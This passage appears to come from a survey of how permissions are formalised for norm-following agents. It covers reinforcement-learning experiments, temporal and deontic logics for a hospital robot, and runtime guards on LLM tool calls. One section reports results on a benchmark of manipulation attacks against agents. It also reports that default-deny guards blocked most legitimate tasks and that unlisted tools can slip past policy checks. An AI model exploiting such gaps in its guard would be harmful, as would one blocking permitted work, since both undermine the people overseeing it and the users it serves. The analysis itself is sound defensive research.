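The experiment used only the combinations in which the ban is in force. If the authorities lifted the ban but left the permission in place, the merchant would earn 88.1 points for doing something that was no longer banned. In a legal code, such a leftover permission would be redundant and harmless.

Neufeld and colleagues mention that suspending a norm may mean solving the linear program again with that norm's weight set to zero. If the designer then copied the ban's new weight to the permission, the permission's offset would also be zero. But the formula for choosing actions does not guarantee this, since each norm has a separate switch. A simple safeguard is to multiply the permission's switch by the ban's, so that the permission adds an offset only while there is a penalty to cancel.

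The switch also prevents the agent from anticipating changes in the code. Each Qᵢ covers the rest of the run, so turning the permission off at step 14 removes all the offsets expected from step 15 onwards. The merchant therefore chooses its route as if the permission would never come, while a person who knew when it would start might wait by the tree. The merchant also treats a permission that is about to expire as if it would last.

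### Permissions in Pac-Man

The algorithm for computing weights requires too much computation for large environments. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), combine normative bolts with neural networks and test them on the arcade game Pac-Man. The player gets 10 points for each food pellet, 500 for clearing the maze, and 200 for eating a ghost that is "scared" because the player has eaten a power pellet. One norm forbids eating ghosts, and a strong permission, again acting as an exception, allows eating the blue ghost but not the orange one.

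To set the weights, the researchers ran 100 trials for each code, with values between 50 and 5,000. They scored the resulting agents on a mixture of game points and compliance, in which higher-ranked norms counted for more. They avoided a strict ranking because it can paralyse an agent. For example, if avoiding collisions always came first, a self-driving car would stay in the garage. Under the code without the permission, the search produced a penalty of 1,637 for eating a ghost. The paper doesn't report the reward for the permission. If that reward was selected independently of the penalty, the two would not necessarily cancel.

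The main results compare two learning algorithms, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The figures are per-game averages over 20 trained agents, each playing 10,000 games. "Violations" are breaches of the ban that the permission doesn't cover.

| Learner and norms | Violations | Uses of the permission | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no norms | 1.854 | 1.854 | 84% | 1,490 |
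| DQN, ban and permission | 0.053 | 1.905 | 90% | 1,214 |
| PPO, no norms | 1.815 | 1.815 | 85% | 1,498 |
| PPO, ban and permission | 0.024 | 0.733 | 88% | 963 |

Both learners almost stop eating the forbidden ghost. DQN uses the permission 2.7% more often than an agent without norms eats blue ghosts, but PPO uses it 60% less often. (The paper reports "nearly 5%" for DQN, apparently from a comparison with PPO's baseline.) Neufeld and colleagues think PPO has trouble using its input features to tell the ghosts apart. If so, a repayment helps only when the learner can recognise the condition that triggers it. Using the permission less breaks no norm, but it lowers PPO's score.

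With the ban alone, DQN scored 869 and PPO 839. With the permission added, DQN scored 345 points higher and PPO 124 points higher, but these agents also trained four times as long.

The permission can also ease a conflict between norms. A further norm requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, which violates a total ban on eating ghosts. Under those two norms, DQN missed the deadline in 41% of games and won 18%. When Neufeld and colleagues added the permission, DQN missed the deadline in 17% of games and won 89%. Without the permission, PPO usually met the deadline by breaking the ban about once per game. With it, PPO's violations fell to 0.40 per game, while missed deadlines rose slightly, from 3.6% to 4.8%.

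The prohibition F(eat_blue ∨ eat_orange) imposes one penalty per step, however many ghosts Pac-Man eats. If Pac-Man ate both ghosts in the same step, it would receive one penalty and one offset from the permission to eat the blue ghost. If the offset equals the penalty, Pac-Man would incur no net penalty for eating the orange ghost. Separate prohibitions for the two ghosts would close this small loophole.

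The deep-learning version combines all rewards and penalties into a single reward, so it has no separate estimates to switch off. If the code changes, the agent has to train again.

None of these experiments can show whether a repayment acts as a permission or as an incentive, because the agents had reasons to do the permitted acts anyway. Wood earns the merchant money, and a merchant with a repayment of 150 instead of 100 would probably also extract wood just once, since it would be carrying some after that. In Pac-Man, a ghost is worth 200 points. The maximum score of 1,795 allows for four ghosts per game, presumably two of each colour, and agents without norms already eat 1.85 blue ones. A better test would be to permit an act that earns nothing in the task and check whether the trained agent does it more often than an agent with no norms.

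## Allowed behaviour and behaviour no rule mentions

Code B permits the hospital robot to use the staff lift, while Code A does not mention the lift. Both codes compile to the same formula, G(w → e), even if a theorem prover does the compiling. In defeasible deontic logic, Code B has an extra defeater for the lift, but neither code has a rule against using it, so the defeater has nothing to block and the list of bad states is the same for both codes.

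An LTL formula divides traces into those that satisfy it and those that violate it, but a code of norms divides acts into three groups: prohibited, explicitly permitted and unmentioned. Compiling the code into a single formula therefore requires a closure rule for the unmentioned acts. Default-allow treats them as permitted, and default-deny treats them as prohibited.

### Two closure rules, two formulas

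Taken literally, default-deny would make Code A impossible to follow. The code's only grant is for escorted visits to the ward, so the robot would be in violation when it started in the corridor. A usable default-deny rule therefore needs a list of acts that require a grant. Suppose the hospital lists three: being in the ward (w), using the staff lift (l) and opening the drugs cabinet (d).

| Act | Code A | Code B | Under default-allow | Under default-deny |
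|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the ward, no escort | prohibited | prohibited | not allowed | not allowed |
| in the ward, escorted | granted | granted | allowed | allowed |
| using the staff lift | unmentioned | granted | allowed | allowed by Code B only |
| opening the drugs cabinet | unmentioned | unmentioned | allowed | not allowed |

Default-allow gives G(w → e) for both codes. Default-deny gives two different formulas:

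- Code A: G((w → e) ∧ ¬l ∧ ¬d)
- Code B: G((w → e) ∧ ¬d)

In the four-state trace from the first section, the robot takes the staff lift and then visits the ward with a nurse. This trace satisfies G(w → e) and Code B's default-deny formula, but not Code A's default-deny formula.

Under a default-deny closure rule, the grant of the lift does affect the formula, but the prohibition on the ward does not. If the hospital deleted that prohibition from either code, the formula would stay the same, because the robot would still need a grant to enter the ward and the only grant requires an escort. A grant has no effect on the formula under default-allow if there is no prohibition for it to narrow, and a prohibition has no effect under default-deny if it covers only acts that already lack a grant.

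The list also limits default-deny, because any action outside it is still allowed by default. If the hospital fits the robot with an arm that can reach the fire alarm, and nobody adds pressing the alarm to the list, the robot is allowed to press it. Von Wright's observation that new kinds of act keep appearing applies here too.

### Keeping both formulas

An engineer could store two formulas for each code and use them together to sort traces into three groups. The ban formula is the compliance specification, G(w → e). The grant formula is the default-deny formula, which is true of traces on which every listed act has a grant.

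| Ban formula | Grant formula | What the trace contains |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | only listed acts that the code grants, if any |
| true | false | no violation, but at least one listed act that no rule mentions |
| false | false | at least one violation |
| false | true | an act that the code both grants and prohibits |

The four-state trace is now in the second row under Code A and in the first row under Code B, so the pair of formulas restores the distinction that a single formula loses. A shield could use this distinction by blocking any action that would make the ban formula false, and asking a member of staff before allowing an action that would make only the grant formula false.

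LTL still has no formula for permission. Both formulas describe sets of traces in the same way, and only the engineer's labels show that one of them is about grants. The two formulas also leave out some of what the hospital decided. Suppose Code B had a second grant, for using the lift when carrying medicine. Its grant formula would not change, because the existing grant already covers every use of the lift. If the hospital later withdrew the general grant, a robot carrying medicine should still be allowed to use the lift, but an engineer with only the two formulas would not know this.

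Permission to do each of two acts does not always include permission to do both at once. If the hospital permits the robot to carry laundry and to carry food, it may still not want the robot to carry them together. A grant formula that checks each act separately accepts the combination, so the engineer has to add a clause that forbids it.

### A new rule about staff equipment

Suppose the hospital adds a rule that the robot must not use staff equipment. The staff lift and the drugs cabinet both count as staff equipment, so the rule yields O(¬l|⊤) and O(¬d|⊤).

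The new rule can be added to Code A without conflict, because the robot could use the lift only because no rule prohibited it. With the prohibition added, the compliance specification becomes G((w → e) ∧ ¬l ∧ ¬d), the same formula that default-deny gave for Code A before the rule existed.

In Code B the new rule conflicts with the grant of the lift, and there are two ways to resolve the conflict:

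- The grant survives as an exception, which gives G((w → e) ∧ ¬d).
- The new rule repeals the grant, which gives G((w → e) ∧ ¬l ∧ ¬d).

Under familiar legal principles, a later rule normally prevails over an earlier one, which supports repeal, but a specific rule normally prevails over a general one, which supports the grant. The hospital therefore has to decide between them. An engineer who kept only G(w → e) would add ¬l and ¬d without noticing that a decision was needed.

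A program can use both formulas to find the conflict by checking whether any trace satisfies the old grant formula for Code B and violates the new ban formula. A trace on which the robot uses the lift meets both conditions, so the code grants something it also prohibits. Before the new rule, no trace could satisfy the grant formula and violate the ban formula.

Software may also resolve the conflict without reporting it. In Neufeld's encoding, an unranked grant blocks the prohibition, so the robot could keep using the lift. Olszewski and colleagues reach the same result with an "obligation with exceptions", which holds only if there is no strong permission to the contrary. Under their definition, adding permissions can remove a conflict from a code but never create one. This is convenient for a theorem prover, but a hospital that meant to repeal the grant may not find out that it still applies.

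### Negative, static and dynamic permission

The staff-equipment rule shows that a grant can matter to the people who make rules as well as to the robot that follows them. David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre, who devised input/output logic, built this difference into their account of permission. They treat norms as pairs of a condition and a consequence because a norm, unlike a statement, is neither true nor false (Makinson and van der Torre, 2003, *What is Input/Output Logic?*). In their logic, an act can be permitted under a given condition in three ways.

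- Negative permission is another name for weak permission.
- Static positive permission is the input/output version of strong permission, which uses at most one permitting norm at a time. (The 2003 overview calls it "forward" permission.)
- Dynamic positive permission is new here. An act has it if adding a prohibition of the act under that condition would make the code prohibit something that is statically permitted under some possible condition.

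Static permission helps a citizen or an official assess a particular act under the current norms. Dynamic permission guides the legislator by identifying prohibitions that would conflict with permissions already given. The two can differ only when norms have conditions.

Suppose the hospital permits the robot to use the lift only when carrying a tray, and no norm mentions the night shift. May the robot use the lift at night?

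| Kind of permission | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| negative | yes | no norm prohibits it |
| static | no | the grant requires a tray, and the condition "at night" does not include one |
| dynamic | yes | a ban on the lift at night would also cover a robot with a tray, which has a grant |

The hospital could still ban robots without trays from the lift at night, since that ban would not affect any grant. Banning all use of the lift at night would create a conflict.

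Negative and static permission also respond differently to new information. If a robot with a tray may use the lift by static permission, it may also do so with a tray at night, because an input/output norm continues to apply when its condition becomes more specific. Makinson and van der Torre point out that negative permission does not have this property. Suppose the only prohibition is on being in the ward without an escort. If we know nothing about the robot's situation, the code yields no prohibition on being in the ward, so being there is negatively permitted. Once we learn that the robot is alone, it is prohibited. An inference from silence therefore has to be checked again whenever a new fact comes in. (In a defeasible logic, a grant has to be checked again too, since a stronger rule such as the hospital's closure for infection can defeat it.)

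### The results of 2023

Olszewski and colleagues extended negative and static permission to a family of sixteen input/output logics, half of which include a consistency check on what they derive. They show that in a coherent code, everything obligatory is strongly permitted and everything strongly permitted is weakly permitted. A code is coherent, roughly, if its obligations do not clash with each other or with any single permission. Code B with the rule about staff equipment is not coherent, because the grant still strongly permits using the lift, but using it is no longer weakly permitted.

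Without the consistency checks, a conflict like this can produce permissions for prohibited actions. In Makinson and van der Torre's original systems, whatever follows logically from an output is also an output. Code B's prohibition and grant together yield both ¬l and l. Every statement follows from this contradiction, so the robot acquires a strong permission to open the drugs cabinet, which the new rule has just prohibited. The newer systems that check consistency and do not add every logical consequence avoid this result.

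Olszewski and colleagues describe a similar problem in voting. A person with Luxembourgish and Polish citizenship must vote in European elections as a Luxembourger and may vote as a Pole, but nobody may vote twice. If a logic allows any obligation to be combined with any permission, it follows that this person may vote in both countries, unless a consistency check blocks the inference.

They also looked for rules that derive all the permissions a code supports and no others, and found them for strong permission in seven of the sixteen logics. The proof requires that no derivation need to use the same norm twice, because using a permission twice would count as combining permissions. Some logics that reason by cases do not meet this requirement, but suitable rules for them may still exist.

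They prove no such completeness result for weak permission, which is difficult because deriving a weak permission means showing that a prohibition cannot be derived. They leave out dynamic permission because the earlier methods for deriving it do not work in logics with a built-in consistency check. The newer logics handle conflicts better, but they do not yet cover the kind of permission that would let the hospital detect a conflict before creating it.

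### Whether a grant adds anything

Some philosophers think strong permission is unnecessary. On their view, an act is permitted either because nobody has prohibited it or because somebody has cancelled its prohibition. Code A's grant of escorted visits cancels part of a ban, leaving the hospital with a narrower one. Code B's grant of the lift has no effect because it cancels nothing. The robot certainly cannot do anything under Code B that it could not do under Code A.

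This view needs permissions that cancel an obligation, as well as permissions that mean no obligation exists. Olszewski and colleagues show why when they consider replacing strong permission with weak permission in their definition of an obligation with exceptions. The exceptions would have no effect, because an act is weakly permitted only if no obligation rules it out, so a weak permission can never be a reason for lifting an obligation.

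Stolpe's *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation* gives a formal account of cancellation. (Derogation is the legal term for the partial repeal of a norm.) The theory gives positive permissions priority over obligations and cuts back the obligations that conflict with them, using a method from the study of how people give up beliefs. This avoids the logical explosion described above. Stolpe replaces static and dynamic permission with two corresponding notions, "exemption" and "antithetic permission".

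Whether Code B differs from Code A depends on how long a cancellation lasts. If it happens only once, when the hospital issues the permission, Code B's permission to use the lift has nothing to cancel. The later ban on staff equipment then applies in full, and Code B does not differ from Code A. But if the permission stays in the code and limits every later ban that conflicts with it, neither an absent nor a cancelled prohibition can replace it, because the prohibition it limits did not exist when the hospital gave permission.

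The grant can still matter even if the hospital can withdraw it at any time, because it can limit what lower authorities may prohibit. The legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin made this point by considering systems with several levels of authority. If a constitution permits something, a town council cannot validly prohibit it, though it could have done so had the constitution been silent. Suppose a ward manager bans the robot from all staff equipment. The ban covers the lift under Code A, but not under Code B, where the hospital's board has granted the robot use of the lift, provided that the board's decisions bind the manager.

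A defender of the reductive view can reply that the board has in fact issued a prohibition, which forbids managers to ban the robot from the lift. This resembles von Wright's suggestion that toleration may amount to a promise not to interfere. The reply accounts for part of what the board did, but a duty not to issue a ban differs from a lack of power to issue one. A manager who had only the duty could breach it, and her ban would stand until somebody withdrew it, whereas the robot could ignore a ban that she had no power to issue. The reductive view would also need to explain this lack of power, and a list of prohibited acts does not seem enough to do that.

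A list of prohibitions is enough if one person writes the rules and the robot only has to comply with the current version. If several people can change the rules, the engineer also has to keep a list of explicit permissions and record who issued each one.

### Learning what is permitted by watching

An agent that learns norms from behaviour also needs a closure rule, because nobody can demonstrate every permitted act. Scheutz and Little (2025) chose a strict one in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner watches agents that follow the norms and treats every action it has not seen in a given state as forbidden there, unless it receives an instruction or evidence to the contrary.

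The algorithm keeps two sets for each state, one of obligated actions and one of permitted actions. Both start empty. For each action that a demonstrator performs in a state, the learner does one of three things:

1. If both sets are empty, it records the action as obligated.
2. If the action is already in either set, it changes nothing.
3. If the action is new and the learner has already recorded another one, it moves any obligated action to the permitted set and adds the new action there.

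A state has one obligated action, several permitted actions or no recorded action. The learner must take the obligated action if there is one, and it uses ordinary reinforcement learning to choose among permitted actions.

Scheutz and Little tested this in a simulated supermarket with 437 positions. They first trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent to find the shopping baskets. The agent lost 1 point per step and 50 per norm violation, and gained 1,000 for reaching the baskets. The norm learner then observed 1,000 of the agent's journeys. Of the 437 positions, 88 were inaccessible or already at the goal. In 278 of the other 349 (80%), the learner recorded a single obligated action.

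With so few choices left, the norm learner completed the task almost every time from the start of training, whereas an ordinary learner needed about 1,500 episodes to reach a high success rate. The norm learner also committed no violations, because the demonstrations contained none and every action in the simulation had a predictable result.

The 278 obligations are less convincing as a description of the supermarket's norms. The simulation monitors twelve norms, including rules against shoplifting, collisions and blocking the exit. None of them governs which way a shopper walks through an empty aisle. All the demonstrations for this task came from one agent that lost points for every step, so it had good reason to take the shortest route whether or not a norm required it. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that the learner may label an action obligatory when it is only the best one, or forbidden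 when it is only suboptimal.

More demonstrations help, because when the learner sees a second action, it infers a choice instead of an obligation. But the learner cannot discover a permission that nobody uses just by watching. It would conclude that the staff lift was forbidden if it watched a hospital robot that followed Code B and always took the ramp, and that the lift was obligatory if it watched a robot that followed Code A and always took the lift.

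Strict default-deny causes another difficulty when actions can have unexpected results. If somebody pushes the robot into a position that no demonstrator occupied, it has no permitted action there, not even one that would return it to a familiar position. Scheutz and Little suggest that it might try actions until it reaches a familiar state, or consult higher-level norms. They also describe a second algorithm that looks for such norms, for example that a shopper must at some point have a basket. They let this algorithm generalize beyond the demonstrations. After seeing shoppers pick up various foods, the robot might conclude that it can take any number of apples, although they note that the observations do not strictly warrant this.

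### Tool calls that no rule mentions

Agents built on large language models act by calling tools, such as a function that cancels an order. The developer knows which tools are available, so default-deny is easier to apply here than in a hospital corridor. Even so, recent systems that check tool calls against temporal rules use different closure rules.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, use default-deny. LeanGuard checks each proposed call against rules about the current situation and the history of earlier events. Its temporal operators look backwards: one means that something happened earlier, for example, and another that a condition has held ever since some event. There are three kinds of rule, and LeanGuard allows a call if and only if

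- at least one permit covers it,
- every requirement that applies is met,
- no applicable rule forbids it, and
- it could evaluate all the relevant rules without an error.

A call that no rule mentions fails the first test. The last test prevents missing information from counting as permission. For example, if a rule forbids refunds on closed accounts and the account's status is missing, the program denies the refund even though it cannot show that the account is closed.

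LeanGuard in effect keeps a grant formula and a ban formula and requires a call to satisfy both. A permit cannot override a rule that forbids the call, so it does not act as an exception to a prohibition. If the hospital used LeanGuard for its robot, the ban on staff equipment would prevail over Code B's grant of the lift. Neufeld's encoding gives the opposite result.

The experiments show that default-deny can block much legitimate work when no rule mentions the actions it requires. On DTap, a benchmark of attempts to manipulate agents, Sankar and colleagues allowed the agents to read a customer's own records and public data, but not to change anything. Averaged over five models, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and the success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom tasks, where legitimate requests required no changes to data, the success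 rate on legitimate tasks stayed the same. The missing grants therefore probably explain more of the loss than the temporal rules do. On another benchmark, where the researchers had written rules to fit the agents' normal work, success fell only from 72.7% to 68.9%, or to 70.9% when agents received an explanation of each denial.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use LTL over finite traces and start from the opposite assumption. A call is safe if the agent can still complete its work without breaking the specification, and the agent may choose any safe call whose arguments are acceptable. One of their rules for booking travel is

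¬(train ∨ flight) W distance-checked

where W, "weak until", works like U but does not require the second event to happen. The agent may not book a train or a flight until it has checked the distance. This formula places no restriction on booking a hotel. If no other rule does either, a hotel booking is safe, although Anand and colleagues do not discuss unmentioned tools explicitly.

In one version, however, MENTOR raises the probability that the language model will choose a safe call that advances the task. This makes other safe calls relatively less likely, though the agent may still make them.

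Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe a similar system, Agent-C, which translates rules about the order of calls into first-order logic instead of LTL. Before each call, a solver checks whether the history so far plus the new call could still be part of a trace that satisfies the specification. This check is close to the satisfiability query for weak permission, and it treats unmentioned acts the same way. For example, a rule that an agent must authenticate a customer before reading an order restricts only the reading of orders. A call to a tool that the specification doesn't mention therefore cannot violate it, though Kamath and colleagues make this point only about their own tool for recording error messages.

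In reported tests on retail and airline tasks, agents using Agent-C conformed to the policy 100% of the time. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), which compares several such systems, gives these results limited weight because the work was still a preprint. Even a perfect conformity score does not show whether the policy is missing a rule it needs. If a developer added a tool for exporting customer records but wrote no rule for it, Agent-C would let an agent use the tool without authenticating anyone.

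The form of a specification can determine whether behaviour that no rule mentions is allowed. *Sapien* (2026) describes acceptable sequences of tool calls with an extended form of regular expressions, and permits a call only if the sequence so far, including that call, could begin one that the policy accepts. A tool that appears in none of these sequences is therefore unavailable. An LTL formula, by contrast, does not constrain propositions it does not mention, so an engineer who wants default-deny has to add the restrictions explicitly.

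The choice between default-allow and default-deny also affects the consequences of translation errors. MENTOR uses language models to turn a written manual into formulas, and Anand and colleagues warn that their procedure does not prove that the formulas capture every requirement. If the translation misses a prohibition under default-allow, the agent can do something the manual forbids, and nobody may notice. A missing permission under default-deny stops the agent from doing something the manual allows, which a user is likely to report.

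## Formalisms that keep permission as a separate statement

In LTL, the engineer has to keep track of what the hospital has permitted. Several other formalisms have a permission operator or allow the engineer to define one, so a permission can be written as a formula, which the engineer can negate or use as the condition of another rule. The operator's meaning is not the same in all of them. Two of the hospital robot's permissions are useful for comparing them: the escorted visit to the ward, which both codes grant, and the use of the staff lift, which Code B grants and Code A does not mention.

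### Permission as a compliant path

Computation tree logic (CTL), the best-known branching-time logic, puts a quantifier over paths in front of each temporal operator. E F φ, for example, means that φ eventually holds on at least one path from the current state. In 2007 Thomas Ågotnes and colleagues adapted CTL to norms. Their Normative Temporal Logic starts from a model of everything that can happen in the building and a set η of forbidden transitions between states. It then has two path quantifiers:

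- O_η means "on every path that contains no forbidden transition";
- P_η means "on at least one path that contains no forbidden transition".

The permission to make an escorted visit becomes P_η F(w ∧ e). It is true in the corridor if the robot can enter the ward with a nurse without breaking a rule on the way. The formula is still true if the robot never enters the ward, because its truth depends on the paths the robot could take as well as the one it does take.

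This is weak permission in a given building, which a model checker can also test from outside LTL. But here the permission is a formula, so it can be part of larger formulas. O_η G P_η F(w ∧ e) means that a compliant robot always keeps a compliant way to make an escorted visit. With k for "the robot is in the pharmacy", P_η F w → P_η F k means that if the robot may enter the ward, it may also enter the pharmacy. LTL cannot state this rule. The formula still only tests η, however. If it is false, somebody has to decide which transitions to remove from η to make it true.

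The logic cannot distinguish the two codes in the lift example. Under both codes, η contains exactly the transitions that leave the robot in the ward without an escort. The building is also the same, so the two codes produce the same model, and every formula has the same truth value under both. For example, P_η F l is true under both. The difference between the codes was lost when the engineer wrote down η.

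The logic also requires every state to have at least one outgoing transition that is not in η. Suppose the robot is alone in the ward and the door has locked behind it, so that every possible transition is another violation. The engineer must still leave at least one of those transitions out of η, or the model is not legitimate.

### Colouring states and transitions

Coloured transition systems can represent the locked ward. *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties* (Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues, 2023) builds on nC+, a language for describing what actions do and which states and transitions are green (acceptable) or red (unacceptable). Here, an engineer writes the norms as logical formulas and uses them to colour an ordinary transition system. The engineer colours both states and transitions because some norms concern actions, such as a ban on smoking, and others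 concern states, such as a limit of four people in a lift.

A type of transition is

- forbidden if every transition of that type from the current state is red;
- obligatory if every green transition from the current state is of that type;
- permitted if at least one transition of that type from the current state is green.

Write 1:F for "F is true in the state where the transition ends" and ◇→ for "some transition from the current state". The robot's permission to make an escorted visit is then

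◇→(1:(w ∧ e) ∧ green)

and its permission to use the lift is ◇→(1:l ∧ green). Both are weak permissions again, but they concern only the next step from the current state. This helps after a violation, when an LTL query that includes the offence finds nothing permitted. If the robot has entered the ward alone, it is now in a red state, but the transition that takes it back to the corridor can be green, so it may leave. If the door has locked and every transition is red, nothing is permitted and every type of transition is both obligatory and forbidden. That describes the robot's situation correctly, though it is no help in choosing what to do.

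Earlier versions of the formalism required a green transition from a green state to end in a green state. Suppose a nurse walks out of the ward and leaves the robot behind. The robot is now in a red state, so the transition that led there must be red, although the robot did nothing. A version for several agents can make the transition red for the nurse and green for the robot. Kulicki and colleagues leave that version aside, but they make the earlier requirement optional.

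Since the colours apply to single steps, a rule such as "one visit only" needs a state that records whether the robot has already been in the ward. Kulicki and colleagues acknowledge that colouring whole paths would be more precise.

Two colours cannot distinguish an explicit permission from the absence of a rule, because the step into the lift is green under both codes. But the colours are ordinary atomic propositions, so an engineer could add another proposition, "granted", and attach it to that step under Code B only. A search for transitions that are both granted and red would then find the conflict that arises when the hospital bans the use of staff equipment. The engineer would still have to add the labels by hand, because the logic does not connect "granted" with the norms.

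### May and must

Modal transition systems, which Kim Larsen and Bent Thomsen introduced in 1988 for developing software designs in stages, also have two kinds of transition. A design marks some transitions as "may" and some of those also as "must". A finished system has to include every must transition and cannot include any transition not marked as may. The builder can keep or drop those marked only as may.

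A must step from the corridor into the lift requires whoever builds the system to keep that step available, though the robot need not take it. No LTL formula can express that requirement. A may step is weaker, since a building in which the lift never opens for the robot also fits the design.

Marking the lift as may under Code A and as must under Code B would therefore distinguish the two codes, but only by changing what Code B grants. Code B merely tolerates the robot's use of the lift, whereas a must step gives the robot something like a claim that the lift will open. If the engineer represents toleration accurately, she marks the lift as may under both codes, and the markings again fail to distinguish them.

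### Permission to admit and permission to ensure

None of the formulas so far distinguishes the robot's actions from the nurse's. For example, P_η F(w ∧ e) is true if the robot could meet a nurse, even if the robot has no way of getting her there. Logics of agency distinguish what an agent brings about from what merely happens.

*Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* uses two factories on a river to introduce the problem. The fish die if the factories together dump more than 100 grams of a pollutant a day, and the smaller factory may dump up to 60. The city permits the larger factory to dump any amount "as long as the fish is not killed". The larger factory's limit is 40 grams if this permission covers only amounts that ensure the survival of the fish, but 100 grams if it covers every amount that admits of their survival, meaning that survival remains possible.

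A second ambiguity is whether some suitable action is permitted or all of them are. Together with the first, this gives four kinds of permission. Suppose the hospital ward has two doors. A nurse is always on duty at the main door, so entering there ensures an escorted visit. A nurse may or may not be at the side door, so entering there makes an escorted visit possible but does not ensure it. The hospital permits the robot to use the main door and forbids it to use the side door.

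| Name in the paper | Meaning | True of an escorted visit? |
|---|---|---|
| weak permission to admit | some permitted action leaves it possible | yes |
| weak permission to ensure | some permitted action guarantees it | yes |
| strong permission to ensure | every action that guarantees it is permitted | yes |
| strong permission to admit | every action that leaves it possible is permitted | no, because of the side door |

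"Strong" permission here is close to free choice. Whichever way the agent brings something about, it has permission to do it that way. Unlike von Wright's strong permission, this does not require anyone to have granted it. If the robot has only one way of boarding the lift, and that way always works, all four permissions hold for the lift under Code A as long as the engineer has assumed default-allow. The strong forms can also hold when no relevant action exists. If the hospital closed the main door for repairs, no action would ensure an escorted visit, so the robot would have strong permission to ensure one.

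Checking a formula that uses this distinction takes only time proportional to the size of the formula multiplied by the size of the model. The paper proves that none of the four permissions is definable from the other three when there are several agents or when actions have uncertain results. With a single agent and predictable actions, admitting and ensuring coincide.

However, the model has to include a non-empty set of permitted actions for every state, so someone must apply the closure rule and decide which permissions override which prohibitions before using the logic. The permissions also cover only one step at a time. The paper leaves longer sequences to future work, giving the example of a child who may eat one ice cream a day, so that having one in the morning rules out another in the afternoon.

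### Granting a permission as an act

Stit logics take their name from "sees to it that". An agent sees to it that φ if its action guarantees φ whatever everyone else does. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) combines this idea with the operators X and U and an operator for what each agent ought to do. The dual of "ought" is "may", written M. At every moment, at least one of the actions open to an agent is allowed.

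With r for the robot, its permission to make an escorted visit is

M_r [r] X(w ∧ e)

which means that the robot has an allowed action that guarantees that it will be in the ward with an escort at the next moment.

Rong and Ding want to formalise the legal relations that the jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished, including privilege, his term for being free to do something. They find two possible meanings of "r has the privilege to φ". One is that r has no duty to see to it that φ is false, which their definitions make true when some allowed action leaves φ possible. The other is that r may see to it that φ, which they make true when some allowed action guarantees φ. These are the two weak permissions of the factory paper. The two meanings coincide if φ describes something that r itself brings about.

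Hohfeld also had a concept of power, the ability to change legal relations, and here the logic can express something the other formalisms cannot. Let m be the ward manager and let ◇ mean "it is possible that". The formula

◇ [m] X M_r [r] X w

means that the manager can do something now that will leave the robot with permission to enter the ward. The first X is necessary because the logic treats everyone's duties at a given moment as fixed, whatever anybody does at that moment. Rong and Ding give the example of a seller who offers somebody a phone at a set price. By accepting the offer, the buyer takes on a duty to pay and gives the seller a duty to hand over the phone.

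So a grant can appear in this logic as an event only if it changes which actions are allowed. When the hospital permits the robot to use the lift, nothing changes, because the robot was already allowed to use it and M_r [r] X l is true both before and after. Rong and Ding also concede that ◇ stands for physical possibility, which Hohfeld insisted is different from legal power. A manager who cannot log in to the hospital's system still has her authority, but the formula for that authority could be false.

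They prove that their axioms yield all the logic's valid formulas, and that a program can decide whether any given formula is valid. Deciding this may take a very long time. For a closely related temporal stit logic without norms, the problem is complete for doubly exponential time, meaning that the time needed can grow as an exponential of an exponential.

### Permissions that depend on rewards

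Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, show that a stit logic can also be practical for learned policies. They describe situations in a probabilistic version of CTL, so a formula can require, for instance, that the probability of ever reaching a playground be below some threshold. In their logic, an agent ought to ensure A if every optimal policy (one with the highest expected reward) ensures A.

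The logic has an operator for "ought" but none for permission. Since it has negation, one can define permission in the usual way: the robot may use the lift if it is not the case that it ought to avoid the lift. But if the ramp is always the robot's best route, every optimal policy avoids the lift, so the robot ought to avoid it and has no permission to use it, even under Code B. Permission therefore depends on the reward function rather than the code. Scheutz and Little's learner similarly misclassified the shortest route as an obligation.

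Ties between policies cause another difficulty because, for simplicity, the model checker considers only one optimal policy. If the lift and the ramp are equally good and the tie-breaking rule selects the ramp, the checker reports that the robot ought to avoid the lift. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas mention that one could check all the optimal policies instead. Checking permissions would require this, because an act is permitted if it occurs under any optimal policy.

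The method works on large models. It was tested with 20 formulas on a model of a cart balancing a pole, which has 50,000 states and over three million transitions. For the seven formulas with reported times, checking an obligation took between 21 and 25 seconds on one computer. By the definition above, checking a permission means answering the same question and reversing the answer, so checking it against a single policy would take just as long.

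Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also start from an obligation that the designers impose and adjust a policy to meet it. In their example, a drone carries hazardous material to a hospital in high winds and has to avoid a children's playground with a probability of at least 0.75. The policy with the highest reward has an expected value of 142 and crosses the playground. Their best method adjusts the policy towards meeting the obligation when it falls short, and towards higher reward when it doesn't, following a different gradient in each case. The resulting policy meets the threshold with an expected value of almost 120.

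They then consider allowing the drone to cross the playground if it visits a checkpoint where staff inspect its cargo. They write this permission as an obligation with an exception: if the probability of crossing the playground is at least 0.75, the probability of visiting the checkpoint must be at least 0.9. To satisfy it, they compute one policy that avoids the playground and another that visits the checkpoint, and keep the better one. The checkpoint policy scores below 40, so the drone keeps avoiding the playground. This happens because the drone's policy has no memory, so the drone cannot switch to the shorter northern route after the inspection. According to Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, the checkpoint would be the better option if it could.

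The formula is also looser than the permission. It does not require the drone to visit the checkpoint before it reaches the playground. A drone that crosses the playground without inspection on 70% of its flights also satisfies the formula, because 0.7 is below the 0.75 threshold. To match the original obligation, the threshold in the condition would have to be 0.25.

### Asking a theorem prover at every step

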